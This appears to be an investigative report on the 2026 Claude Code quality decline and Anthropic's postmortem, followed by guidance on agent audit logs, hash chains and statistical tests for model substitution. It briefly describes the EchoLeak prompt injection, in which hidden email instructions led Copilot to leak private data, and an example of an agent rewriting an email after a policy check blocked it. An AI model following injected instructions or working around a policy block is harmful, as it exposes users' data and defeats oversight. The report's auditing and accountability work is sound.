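Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on GitHub on 6 April and posted the same answer on Hacker News as bcherny. He wrote that hiding the reasoning was "a UI-only change", meaning it changed what users could see, not how much the model thought. It also saved the time spent writing summaries. He suggested that when Claude analysed the logs, it might have found no reasoning in them and not realised that it was hidden.

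Cherny also named two changes that could have reduced the reasoning itself. On 9 February, Anthropic made "adaptive thinking" the default with Opus 4.6, so the model decides on each turn how long to reason. On 3 March (4 March in the postmortem), it lowered Claude Code's default effort to medium. Anyone who wanted more reasoning could raise the effort again or switch adaptive thinking off.

His point about hidden text does not answer the analysis, because Vanik's report used signature lengths to get round that problem, and the drop began before the text was hidden. He was right about the change to the default effort, which Anthropic reversed the next day and later listed among the causes.

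The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic had told users about the lower default. Cherny wrote that a dialog box had announced it and let them opt out, but one commenter had noticed nothing until the quality of the output "nosedived". *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Pro plan customers using Claude's desktop version or Cowork, a related product, could not change the setting at the time, so they could not follow Cherny's advice.

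Several users replied that they had already chosen high effort and still got poor work. Cherny asked for session identifiers, and about five hours after his first reply he reported on five transcripts from one user. The sessions were set to high effort throughout. Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, including a version number and a list of software packages. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning, and recommended switching it off while Anthropic investigated.

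Any user could use that setting to turn adaptive thinking off and see whether results improved, but the reports conflicted. One commenter reported a huge improvement. The user who had supplied the transcripts kept getting poor results and concluded that turning it off wasn't the answer. Neither described running the same tasks with adaptive thinking on and off.

Anthropic had meanwhile closed the GitHub issue. Commenters complained that Cherny was admitting a possible fault on Hacker News while the official record implied that users only had to change their settings. Another commenter defended him, saying he had received new data between the two replies. That seems a fair defence of Cherny, but it doesn't explain why the issue was still closed days later.

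### The postmortem of 23 April

Anthropic had begun looking into complaints in early March, but neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first. When it published its findings on 23 April, it named three changes, all of them in Claude Code and related products:

- From 4 March to 7 April, the lower default effort affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.
- From 26 March to 10 April, the caching bug made the same two models lose their earlier reasoning. Anthropic believes that this also explains why some customers' usage limits drained so fast, because each request had to process text again that the cache would normally have supplied.
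- From 16 to 20 April, a line in the system prompt told the models to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. It affected Opus 4.7 as well, and the 3% drop that Anthropic later measured appeared in both Opus models.

The company said its models' weights and the API had been fine throughout, so it did not apologise for the weights. It reset every subscriber's usage limits and promised that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code instead of the version for testing new features.

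Anthropic had changed its position considerably. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, writes that the company had initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. In the postmortem, Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made the diagnosis possible.

It leaves out Cherny's finding about turns with no reasoning. Agent Hypervisor suggests that the caching bug may have caused those turns, or that closer study didn't support the suspicion about adaptive thinking. The caching bug seems an unlikely cause, because it deleted reasoning that Claude had already done, and Cherny described turns on which Claude had done none. He might have been reading records from which the bug had already removed the reasoning, but only Anthropic can check that.

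Users found other gaps. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that some had noticed Claude Code passing work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected. One user found instructions to be brief still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal, though the wording he saw may have been different from the line Anthropic withdrew. He then wrote a script to counteract five problems, including the effects of those instructions, and got better output. InfoQ takes the improvement as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script counteracted all five problems at once, so the result can't show which of them mattered.

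### A decline that began in February

InfoQ also finds that the symptoms in the GitHub analysis "align closely" with the three causes in the postmortem. The symptoms do, but the dates don't. The weekly figures from Vanik's report, set beside the known changes, look like this:

| Week beginning | Files read per edit | Changes that week |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
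| 9 February | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default with Opus 4.6 |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort falls to medium; reasoning text starts to disappear from logs |
| 9 March | 2.2 | Reasoning text disappears completely |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Caching bug ships |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

Most of the decline came before 4 March. The caching bug appeared a week before the logs end, and the prompt line was added two weeks after. Of Anthropic's three causes, only the lower default effort could have affected most of the bad period, and Vanik wrote that he was running at maximum effort with adaptive thinking off. He didn't say when he chose those settings, but if it was before March, the lower default did not affect him.

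The release of Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking fits the dates better. Cherny listed adaptive thinking among the changes that would have affected the February figures. But Anthropic introduced the model and adaptive thinking together, so their effects can't be separated in the logs. A commenter on Hacker News recalled that Opus 4.5 denied responsibility for failures less often, which is weak evidence that the new model was the cause. If it was, Anthropic might reasonably not have called it a fault, because a vendor has no obvious bug to report when a model it considers better overall reads fewer files.

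Chance could also explain part of the fall. The first week's figure of 21.8 covers only three days of logs, and even the drop from 6.3 to 2.8 depends on one person's mix of tasks. Still, something probably changed in February for users like Vanik, and the most likely cause is the arrival of Opus 4.6 with its adaptive thinking. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would run the same tasks on Opus 4.5 and on Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking on and off.

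The claim that the API was unaffected is hard to judge from outside. Two commenters on Hacker News described a similar decline in Claude models when used in other coding tools. Neither offered measurements, but if they were right, faults in Claude Code can't be the whole explanation.

The press also reported some figures, but they are weak evidence of a decline. Nolan cites Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, who told Forbes that his team had measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality but did not describe how. She also cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of test tasks. The older Opus 4.1 did so in 51%, so this is evidence of a long-standing weakness rather than a decline in spring 2026.

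### The throttling charge

Many users suspected that Anthropic had simply made its models worse. VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* reports accusations that it did so deliberately or because it was short of computing power, leaving customers paying the same price for a weaker product. Vanik made the most specific accusation, writing on Hacker News that Anthropic had made reasoning depth on subscription plans vary with load, hidden the reasoning text "so no one could notice", and then run at about a tenth of the earlier depth almost around the clock for a month.

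Anthropic had a reason to save computing power. It told Nolan that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, especially at peak hours, and that computing power was a constraint across the industry. Its annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in early April. It had suffered outages, and it had tightened session limits at peak times, a change it expected to affect about 7% of users, according to TechDefused's *Anthropic pushes back on claims of Claude degradation as user complaints mount*. It had also tested withholding Claude Code from about 2% of new sign-ups to its $20 plan.

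Anthropic made at least one saving without announcing it. Agent Hypervisor describes an analysis by a user, Sean Swanson, of 119,866 requests, which found that on 6 March Claude Code began keeping much of its cached text for five minutes instead of an hour. An Anthropic employee confirmed that this was an intentional optimisation. Agent Hypervisor later attributed the cache problems to the caching bug in the postmortem, but that can't be right for the March shift, since the bug shipped twenty days after it. Caching text for less time can use up a customer's allowance faster, but it doesn't make the model reason less.

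There is good evidence of a shortage, but much less that Anthropic responded by varying the depth of reasoning. The best available data are Vanik's own, and they don't support his claim very well. Before the reasoning text disappeared, blocks outside Pacific working hours were about 10% longer than those within them. Afterwards they were 18% shorter, though users had predicted they would be longer if Anthropic were rationing during the American working day. The report's explanation is that the lowest points, at 5 p.m. and 7 p.m., fall when Americans use the internet most. That is possible, but Vanik singled out those hours after seeing the results.

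Its other argument is that reasoning had become more erratic. The best hour's median signature was 2.6 times as long as the worst hour's before the change and 8.8 times as long afterwards. But the new maximum comes from 1 a.m., which had only 13 blocks. Without the two hours with 50 blocks or fewer, the ratio goes back to 2.6. The report also estimates the overall fall at about 73%, which leaves roughly a quarter of the original depth, not a tenth.

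Anthropic has repeatedly denied the charge. In 2025 it wrote, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Cherny answered the 2026 version with "This is false". In the second postmortem, Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models and that it had immediately confirmed that its API and inference layer (the part of the serving system that runs the model) were unaffected. It published no supporting measurements, such as the average length of reasoning by hour or a comparison between subscribers and API customers. Outsiders therefore have to trust the denial, and they also have to trust the explanation that hiding the reasoning changed only the display.

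The dispute is partly about what counts as degradation. Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default effort after its own tests showed "slightly lower intelligence" in return for much less waiting. Cherny described the medium setting as a good balance between intelligence, speed and cost. Customers who relied on the old default got a weaker product, and the company saved computing power. Anthropic's denial can still be accurate if "our models" means the weights and how it serves them, because a default in Claude Code is neither. The change also differs from throttling by load, since the lower default applied at all hours.

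Anthropic said it made the caching change so that resumption would be faster and cheaper for users. InfoQ quotes a commenter who suspected that "latency" was an excuse for cutting the company's own costs. Processing fewer tokens would serve both purposes, so the design of the change isn't enough to tell which mattered more.

One commenter asked Vanik to compare the amount of reasoning when the same prompts are sent through a subscription and through the API. This test would have helped most, and repeating it at busy and quiet hours would also have tested for the effect of load. Nobody in the discussion produced such a comparison, so there is still little direct evidence of load-based throttling, although the alleged motive is plausible.

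### Why so few users could check

Other operators could have tested whether Vanik's results were specific to him, but most of them had lost the necessary records. Claude Code deletes old session logs from the user's computer by default. Vanik said it does this after 20 days, while another commenter in the same discussion thought it was 30. When Cherny replied on 6 April, the remaining logs would therefore have gone back only to 17 March or 7 March. Either way, users who had not changed the setting had almost nothing from before the first admitted change on 4 March, and no baseline from early February.

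Vanik's baseline is so short because he had lost most of his January logs. He advised other users to keep theirs for 365 days. He also asked Anthropic to report the number of reasoning tokens in each response even when it hides the reasoning text, which would let operators measure changes in reasoning length without estimating it from encrypted signatures.

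## The records an operator can keep

Even Ben Vanik's detailed analysis left uncertain how much Claude had reasoned and when Vanik had chosen his settings. An operator can avoid some of these gaps by deciding in advance what to record, but not all of them, because the vendor withholds part of what happens.

### What to record

The log needs entries for both successful and failed requests. An operator that saves only failures has no baseline, so it can't show that failures have become more common.

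| Field | What to record | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Every message sent, including the history that the harness adds | User error, such as an instruction the user has forgotten giving |
| Output | The full answer and the reason the model stopped | A length limit that cut the answer short |
| Model | The name requested and the exact version returned | An alias that moved to a new snapshot |
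| Fingerprint | Any backend identifier the vendor returns | A backend change under the same model name |
| Settings | The values sent and the values returned | A changed default |
| Client version | The version of the harness or programming library | A fault in the harness, like Claude Code's caching bug |
| System prompt | The text, or a hash that points to a stored copy | A colleague's edit |
| Retrieved documents | A copy or hash of each, with its source | An edited policy page, or instructions hidden in a document |
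| Tool calls | Arguments, results, errors and approvals | A tool or partner that returned something false |
| Times | Start and end, in one time zone | A vendor fault with different dates |
| Request identifier | The vendor's own reference | Confusion over which request is in dispute |
| Reasoning length | The number of reasoning tokens, if available | A cut in how much the model reasons |

A hash is a short code computed from a text, and in practice any change to the text changes the code. Comparing hashes shows that a prompt changed but not how, so the operator also needs to keep one copy of each version.

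The safest record is the vendor's response exactly as it arrived. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers, the API silently disables reasoning for a request if a program switches it on or off partway through a turn. The sign of this is a response with no reasoning blocks. Settings returned in a response can also be misleading. If a program changes the reasoning effort during a conversation, OpenAI's API still reports the effort set for the request as a whole, not the new one.

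Tool calls need the most detail. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log entry with eight fields that separates what the model proposed from what ran and what changed as a result. The entry also stores any human approval, along with the question the person saw. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second attempt. A log with only the final email would omit the block and the rewrite, so the run would appear to have had no problems.

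Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a field that no entry contains, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent broke the rule, however many events the log holds.

### What investigators ask for

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what an investigator would want to know after an agent causes harm. They draw on safety methods from fields such as aviation, and trace each incident through three classes of cause:

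- System factors are the same wherever the agent runs. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt and the "scaffolding", which is roughly what this report calls the harness.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular use, such as an ambiguous request, a tool with too many permissions or a web page with false information.
- Cognitive errors are the agent's mistakes closest to the harm. It may overlook an input, misjudge what the input means, choose badly or carry out a good choice wrongly. Ezell and colleagues use these labels to describe behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do.

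Investigators need activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools to tell these apart. The logs cover the inputs and outputs of every component, including the model's reasoning. System documentation includes the system's exact version, its settings and a log of changes. Tool details include permissions, errors and the tool's state before and after the agent used it. In a serious case, investigators may also need access to the system itself to rerun the incident. An operator can supply most of the contextual evidence, but the vendor has to supply the training records and the model's change log.

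Researchers showed that an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private data, a vulnerability known as EchoLeak. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. They wanted the email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning and the change log for Copilot's defences. A business using Copilot might have had the email, but probably little else on that list.

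### What stays with the vendor

Operators cannot access the weights, the routing or, often, the system prompt. More recently, they have also lost access to the raw reasoning. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary.

Anthropic now offers no display setting that returns the raw text of a model's reasoning. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but it is off by default on recent models. McCanna found a 600-character signature and no reasoning in his own logs, and advised people to learn about this before promising anyone an audit trail. He understood that customers could get the full text under an enterprise agreement. OpenAI also returns only a summary, and only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes much the same arrangement, with an encrypted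 signature and an optional summary.

An operator could ask the model to explain its reasoning in its answer, but Anthropic says several of its models may refuse such requests. OpenAI and Google report the number of reasoning tokens. Anthropic includes reasoning in the output tokens it bills, so an operator can estimate the length of the reasoning by subtracting the visible output tokens from the billed total.

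The vendors say they do this mainly to prevent copying. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's output, and reasoning is especially valuable for this. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes industrial-scale campaigns with thousands of fake accounts, and argues that the copies can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. It adds that reasoning can contain private information, which encryption protects if a transcript leaks. In *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, OpenAI also cites safety.

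These reasons are plausible, but honest operators lose evidence too. An exception is gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how companies serving the model can return its raw reasoning, so operators can log it.

The loss matters less for some disputes than for others. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave raw reasoning out of their recorder because it varies between providers and raises privacy and property concerns, and because contracts may prohibit logging it. It is usually easier to establish what the agent did than why, and having the reasoning text would not establish whether it is truthful.

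The protections against copying also make it harder to test what caused a behaviour. Suppose an operator wants to rerun a long session with one line of the system prompt removed. On Anthropic's newest models, if the operator sends back the old encrypted reasoning with an edited prompt, the API returns an error or, if the operator has opted in, drops the reasoning. OpenAI applies a similar rule from GPT-6.2 onwards. The rerun therefore lacks both the deleted line and the original reasoning. Restarting both versions from the first message gives a cleaner comparison, although the two sessions may then develop differently.

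### Making a log credible to others

An operator's accurate log may still fail to persuade a vendor or a court, because the operator could have edited it. The simplest protection is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but refuses changes and deletions. Its value depends on how much the vendor or court trusts whoever runs the storage. Nian and colleagues rank append-only storage below hash chains, and hash chains below digital signatures.

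In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose that a company stores documents for its customers and runs an agent that manages them. One morning the agent deletes a customer's signed lease. The log has these three entries, with invented hashes of four characters instead of the 64 in common use:

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11. The customer writes, "Delete the old draft of my lease" | None | 7c1e |
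| 2 | 10:02:14. The listing tool returns lease_A (draft) and lease_B (signed) | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | 10:02:19. The agent calls the delete tool on lease_B, and the tool returns "done" | b940 | 2da8 |

Each entry's hash covers its contents and the previous hash. If H is the hash function, then h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁) and h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂). Suppose an employee later changes the customer's words to "Delete my lease". The hash of entry 1 becomes 51f3, which doesn't match the 7c1e in entry 2. If the employee updates entry 2 to match, its hash changes too, which breaks the link to entry 3.

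But an employee who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute every hash, and the forged chain will look valid. Someone else therefore has to hold a copy of the last hash. The company could email it to the vendor each night, or send it to a timestamping authority, which signs the hash together with the time. The authority never sees the log's contents. Its signature proves that the entries existed by that time, so the company can't have invented its February baseline during a dispute in April. An employee could still alter an entry before it is timestamped, so more frequent timestamps leave less time to do this.

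Bindschaedler and colleagues prefer to publish the hashes on a public blockchain when two organisations haven't agreed on a neutral third party. They accept that an agreed auditor or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler. Most operators and vendors already have a contract where they could name one.

None of this shows that an entry was true when the company's software wrote it. If a bug attributed another customer's message to this one, the chain would preserve the mistake. Bindschaedler and colleagues likewise say that if an attacker has taken over the machine, the chain protects the older entries but can't show that new ones are true.

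A signed response would let an operator show that it had not made up the model's output. The vendor would sign the input, output, model version and time with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key could check that the vendor had sent that output. The signature would also prove which model version the vendor named, but not that the vendor had actually used that version.

Anthropic's "signature" field doesn't do this, despite its name. The cryptographer Matthew Green tested it for *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) and concluded that it holds encrypted, tamper-protected data and apparently no signature. Some conversations leave no state on the vendor's servers, so vendors send the encrypted reasoning to the operator, who has to return it on the next turn. Only the vendor has the key, so an outsider can't check the data independently.

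The new rule against edited conversations may offer a partial substitute. Anthropic's API compares each reasoning block with the system prompt, tools and messages that came before it. An investigator could use the operator's account to resend a logged conversation, then a copy with one word changed. If the API accepts the original and rejects the altered copy, the logged input is probably genuine. Anthropic didn't design the check for this purpose, and the investigator would still be relying on Anthropic.

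A log can also mislead if it is incomplete, and a hash chain doesn't reveal an event that the harness never recorded. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a hypothetical example in which an agent's signed log lists three emails and verifies correctly, while the company's mail gateway lists four. They propose keeping a second record that neither the agent nor the team running it controls.

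*Hearsay* (2026), a benchmark of agent logs, suggests that logs written by anything other than the harness are rare. The harness was the only writer in all sixteen agent frameworks it audited. Readers with only the harness's log could name the fault in up to nine runs in ten, but the best of them noticed just half of the alterations. Zhao and colleagues also cite a test from the project in which a hash chain over the harness's own log caught none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while an outside log caught all 28. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has called for logs that agents can't tamper with.

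### Who deleted the lease?

The storage company and the vendor might consider three explanations for the lost lease: the customer requested it, the listing tool misreported the files, or the model version had changed. Zhao and colleagues recommend agreeing on which records would settle a claim, and who writes them, before anyone looks at the results.

Checking the first explanation requires the full conversation. On its own, entry 1 seems to count against the vendor, because it is a request to delete a draft and lease_B was signed. But if the customer had written a minute earlier that "the signed one is the old draft", the same entry would support the vendor. Approvals also need context. If the agent asked "Shall I go ahead?" and the customer clicked yes, the log shows only that someone using that account clicked yes. Zhao and colleagues distinguish this kind of confirmation from an authorisation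 tied to a particular action, which here would have to name lease_B.

To test the second explanation, the company needs a record that the listing tool didn't write, such as the file store's own history. If that history shows that lease_B was signed at 10:02:14, entry 2 is correct and the tool reported the files accurately. If entry 2 had labelled lease_B a draft, the agent would have been acting on false information, and the tool would have been at fault. The file store should also show which account made the deletion. If the agent shares an account with the staff, this can't prove that the agent did it, so the agent should have its own account.

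To check the third explanation, the company compares the model version and fingerprint in entry 3 with those from the previous week. If neither has changed, the alias still pointed to the same model, although a serving fault is still possible. If the version changed that morning, the change may have caused the deletion, but the timing could be a coincidence. The company can rerun the request on both versions, using a copy of the folder. If the new version deletes lease_B in 14 of 50 runs and the old one in 1 of 50, the change is a likely cause. If both delete it about once in 50 runs, the customer was probably unlucky and would have faced the same risk a week earlier.

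Suppose the tool was accurate, the customer asked for only the draft to be sent, and both versions occasionally make this mistake. The company then has good evidence that the agent chose the wrong file. It still doesn't know why, and a vendor that blames an ambiguous prompt could be partly right. The company could test this by naming the file in the request and running it another 50 times.

### Storage, privacy and deletion

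The hashes require little time, storage or money. On synthetic workloads, Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and publishing the hashes for 100,000 events cost $2.30. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that also checks each action before it runs. Neither system would noticeably slow an agent that takes several seconds per step.

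The text takes up far more space, because a harness typically resends the whole conversation on every turn. If each of 100 turns adds 8 kilobytes, saving every input in full takes about 40 megabytes, while saving each new message once takes 0.8 megabytes. At a thousand such sessions a day, that is roughly 15 terabytes a year compared with 0.3 terabytes. Saving each message once works only if the log also records which messages the harness included in each request, because otherwise an operator couldn't see a caching bug like Claude Code's in the log.

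Privacy is a harder problem, since a complete log contains whatever customers told the agent. Bindschaedler and colleagues store the text separately from the hash chain and encrypt each event with its own key, so an operator can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without exposing the rest. This protection is weaker if a court orders the operator to hand over the key for a whole batch, because that key decrypts every event in it.

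The same separation helps when a customer asks for their data to be deleted. The operator can delete the text but keep its hash, so the chain can still be verified, though nobody can then prove what the text was. If the text is short, such as a phone number, the hash can also reveal it, because an attacker can hash every possible number and look for a match. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing prevents this, as long as the operator deletes that value with the text.

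Vendors delete records too. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. An operator that finds a problem after two months may therefore have a valid request identifier for records the vendor has already deleted. As soon as an operator suspects a fault, it should ask the vendor to preserve the relevant records.

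OpenAI and Anthropic also offer approved customers contracts under which they store nothing by default. This protects customers' data but removes the vendor's copy of each request, which could have served as a second record independent of the operator's. OpenAI still returns encrypted reasoning to these customers. It is worth keeping because OpenAI might be able to decrypt it for an investigation if it still has the key. OpenAI's documentation describes using the encrypted text only to continue a conversation, so an operator that wants it decrypted would have to negotiate that.

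## Testing which model an interface is serving

In April 2026, Anthropic said that its models' weights had been fine throughout the complaints about Claude Code. The vendor might similarly tell the retailer with the refused refunds that the model has not changed. The retailer can compare last week's answers with this week's, but answers to the same question often differ even when nothing has changed, so it has to show that they now differ by more than they used to.

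A change in any layer of the product, not only the model's weights, can shift the answers, so a clear difference shows that something changed but doesn't identify which layer. If the test finds no difference, there may still have been a change too small or too rare for it to detect.

### Why the same input gives different answers

Most of the variation is deliberate, because the serving stack picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. At temperature 0 the stack takes the most probable token, so the same input should always produce the same answer.

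In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, reports the results of giving a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

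The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

A model's answers to the same prompt can vary because a server handles many customers' requests together, and the size of this batch affects the order in which numbers are added. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single customer can see or control. Changing the order creates tiny rounding differences. When two tokens are almost equally probable, such a difference can change which one is chosen and so alter the rest of the answer. Many engineers blamed parallel processors that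 finish in an unpredictable order, but He found that this isn't the cause when a language model answers a question, because the calculation gives identical results every time the server processes exactly the same group of requests.

He's team rewrote the calculations so that their order stayed the same whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the best version took 42 seconds instead of 26. If a vendor offered this and kept everything else fixed, a single different answer would be good evidence of a change. Otherwise, the operator needs statistical tests to detect one.

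Anthropic has been accused of reducing Claude's reasoning at busy times, but batching alone can make answers differ between busy and quiet hours. There is no obvious reason for the rounding differences it causes to make answers worse on average, though, so a consistent fall in quality at peak times would need another explanation.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a comparison of two samples. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted reference, P, and from the API, Q. The null hypothesis is that the two are the same:

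H₀: π(x)P(y | x) = π(x)Q(y | x)

Here π(x) is the share of the test that uses prompt x, and P(y | x) is the probability that the reference gives answer y to it. In other words, every possible answer to every prompt in the test is equally likely from both sources.

Counting how often each answer appears won't work for long answers, because two of them almost never match word for word. Gao and colleagues instead measure how alike the answers are, using a score k for each pair. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity within each source to the similarity between them:

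MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

E means the average, p and p′ are two independent answers from P, and q and q′ are two from Q. If the sources are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

Suppose the retailer asks about one borderline refund and the assistant answers only "approve" or "refuse". Last week it approved 80% of the time, and this week it approves 60%. Let k be 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't. Two of last week's answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and two of this week's with probability 0.52. An answer from last week matches one from this week with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

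For longer answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. An MMD estimated from a sample is rarely zero, so the tester also needs to know how large it gets by chance. One way is to mix the two sets of answers, split them at random and recalculate the MMD, many times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give an MMD as large as the original, the tester rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

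In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia, in five languages, for up to 50 tokens each. An average of ten answers per prompt, or 250 from each source, was enough to detect various alterations with a median probability of 77.4%. The alterations included quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save money, and watermarking, which biases the choice of words so that the text can later be recognised. The test also usually detected 42 steps of extra training, even when the training was on code and the test was on Wikipedia. Swapping one model for another was easiest to detect, except within the Llama family, where the probability of detection for some pairs was about 75%.

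Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint was one company's service for one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta had published. The researchers accepted both the full-precision and 16-bit versions of a model as legitimate, and counted an endpoint as different only if it differed from both. Eleven endpoints differed, including Perplexity's for all four models and Amazon Bedrock's for three. Each audit cost a dollar at most, so customers could afford to do the same.

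A different output distribution isn't necessarily worse. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its answers looked less varied than the original's, which a different sampling setting could explain. On a coding test, the distance between endpoints correlated only moderately with the difference in their accuracy. The paper discloses that Liang had a conflict of interest as a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine companies in the audit. All of Together's endpoints passed. Gao and colleagues say they didn't share the work with any of the companies before publication, and they released their code and data.

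The audit is now out of date, and its method works best for models with publicly available weights, such as Llama. An operator that uses Claude or GPT has no reference weights to run. It can use its own earlier answers from the API as the reference, P, which tests whether the service has changed since then but can't show that the service ever ran the advertised model. Collecting 250 short answers each month would be an inexpensive way to check for changes, provided that the prompts and settings stay the same.

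### Small changes and honest ones

A vendor or reseller that wanted to cut costs quietly wouldn't replace the model for every request. If it sends a share ρ of requests to a substitute R and the rest to P, the API's distribution is a mixture, Q = (1 − ρ)P + ρR. Putting this into the formula gives:

MMD(P, Q) = ρ² × MMD(P, R)

At a share of 1%, the distance is therefore one ten-thousandth of the distance for a complete swap, and a sample of 250 answers has almost no chance of revealing it. *API-TAIL* (October 2026) focuses on these small shares because they save a provider money while leaving most answers unchanged. The provider has to return only text, but the auditor must have the real model's weights to calculate how likely that model was to write it.

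*API-TAIL* also deals with honest providers that run the right model but choose their own temperature, default system prompt and other settings, usually without documenting them. An auditor who compares an API with a single reference set-up can mistake any of these choices for a model substitution.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (July 2026) gives figures for how often this would happen. Its audit estimates the share of requests sent to a substitute model. In the test below, every request had changed in the way described.

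| What had changed | Estimated share substituted | How often the audit raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly different temperature | 4% | 8% |
| Much higher temperature | 11% | 30% |
| Temperature 0 | 30% | 60% |
| Reasoning effort, between minimal and high | 14% | 61% |
| A different model | 53% | 78% |

The paper emphasises the first and last rows, which differ by a factor of 13. The fourth row matters more for the disputes over Claude, because a large change in reasoning effort set off the alarm almost as often as a different model did. A vendor that only lowered the default effort could therefore appear to have swapped the model. The estimated share distinguishes these two cases better, although it was far too low for the real substitution.

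Zhu and colleagues' 2025 rank test, summarised in *DiFR* (2025), ranks one answer from the API among typically a hundred from a local copy of the model. If both are the same model, the API's answer should be equally likely to have any rank. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses only the summaries that many customers now get instead of the model's reasoning. A second model writes Claude's summaries, so a test might detect a change in that model rather than in Claude.

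Testing is much cheaper when an API reports token probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly request a single token and average the log probabilities. These vary slightly between runs, but the averages are steady enough to reveal a single extra step of training. The method costs about a thousandth as much as earlier ones, so an operator could afford to run it every hour. However, it is so sensitive that it will also detect changes that make no difference to anyone's work.

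### How many runs it takes to see a decline

Most operators care less about whether the answers have changed than about whether they have got worse. The usual way to find out is to score a fixed test set as pass or fail in two periods and compare the pass rates. How many runs this takes depends on two choices. A significance level of 5% means that, if nothing has changed, the operator has a 5% chance of a false alarm. A power of 80% means that, if the pass rate has really fallen by a given amount, the operator has an 80% chance of noticing. For pass rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent runs needed in each period is approximately:

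n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from using a 5% significance level in a test that counts both falls and rises, and the 0.84 comes from 80% power. For a fall from 80% to 77%, n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1771) ÷ 0.0009, or about 2,900.

| Fault | Overall pass rate | Runs needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 20 points on every request | 80% to 60% | 80 |
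| Costs 10 points on every request | 80% to 70% | 290 |
| Costs 3 points on every request | 80% to 77% | 2,900 |
| Costs 20 points on 10% of requests | 80% to 78% | 6,500 |
| Costs 20 points on 1% of requests | 80% to 79.8% | 630,000 |

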